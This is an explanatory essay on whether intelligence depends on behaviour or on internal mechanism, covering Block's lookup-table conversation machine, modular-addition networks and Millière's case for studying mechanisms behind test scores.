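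One view is that if two systems always behave the same way, it doesn't matter how they work inside. The Turing test rests on this view, and Block describes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal as an especially influential attempt to define intelligence by behaviour. Turing wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, machines and anything else. For many purposes the view is clearly right. If two programs return the same sorted lists quickly enough, a customer has no reason to care which algorithm they use. The view is also reasonable when applied to safety, because a system affects the world through what it does, so replacing it with one that did the same thing in every situation would make nobody safer.

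In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input, and one could still be intelligent while the other was not.

Block's example is a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers have written a table of every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but the programmers would have done all the thinking when they wrote the table. One objection is that the machine could not reply after an hour, but a longer table would fix this, since no person talks for ever.

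Nobody could build this machine. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, and his example is hard to dismiss as an argument about what intelligence means. But because a complete table would be so large, behaviour can still be evidence about the process behind it. A system of limited size that talks sensibly about almost anything can't be using a complete table, so it must be producing its replies in a way that needs less storage.

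For modular addition with p = 59, a lookup table needs only 3,481 entries and would agree with the Clock and Pizza networks on every sum. That is enough for someone who only wants correct sums, but it doesn't show whether a network has learned to add. Holding some sums back from training can test this, because a table of the training examples would have no entry for them.

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Raphaël Millière gives a more practical reason to care about mechanisms. He argues that there are hard limits to what high scores on behavioural tests can show about intelligence, and that researchers should uncover the mechanisms behind them. One limit is that scores cover only the inputs somebody tried. If researchers find that a network really adds its two inputs, they can predict its answer to sums nobody has tested.

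This reason doesn't require the mechanism to resemble a human one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's strategy as not competent only because people do it differently. A network that reliably finds sums by taking the midpoint of two points on a circle can add, even though few people do it that way.

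If two systems were already known to agree on every input, Millière's reason would not apply, because there would be no untested inputs left to predict. But unless there are few enough inputs to try them all, as with the 3,481 sums, nobody can establish that agreement without making assumptions about the mechanisms. So even someone who cares only about behaviour usually needs to know something about how two systems work before claiming that they behave the same.
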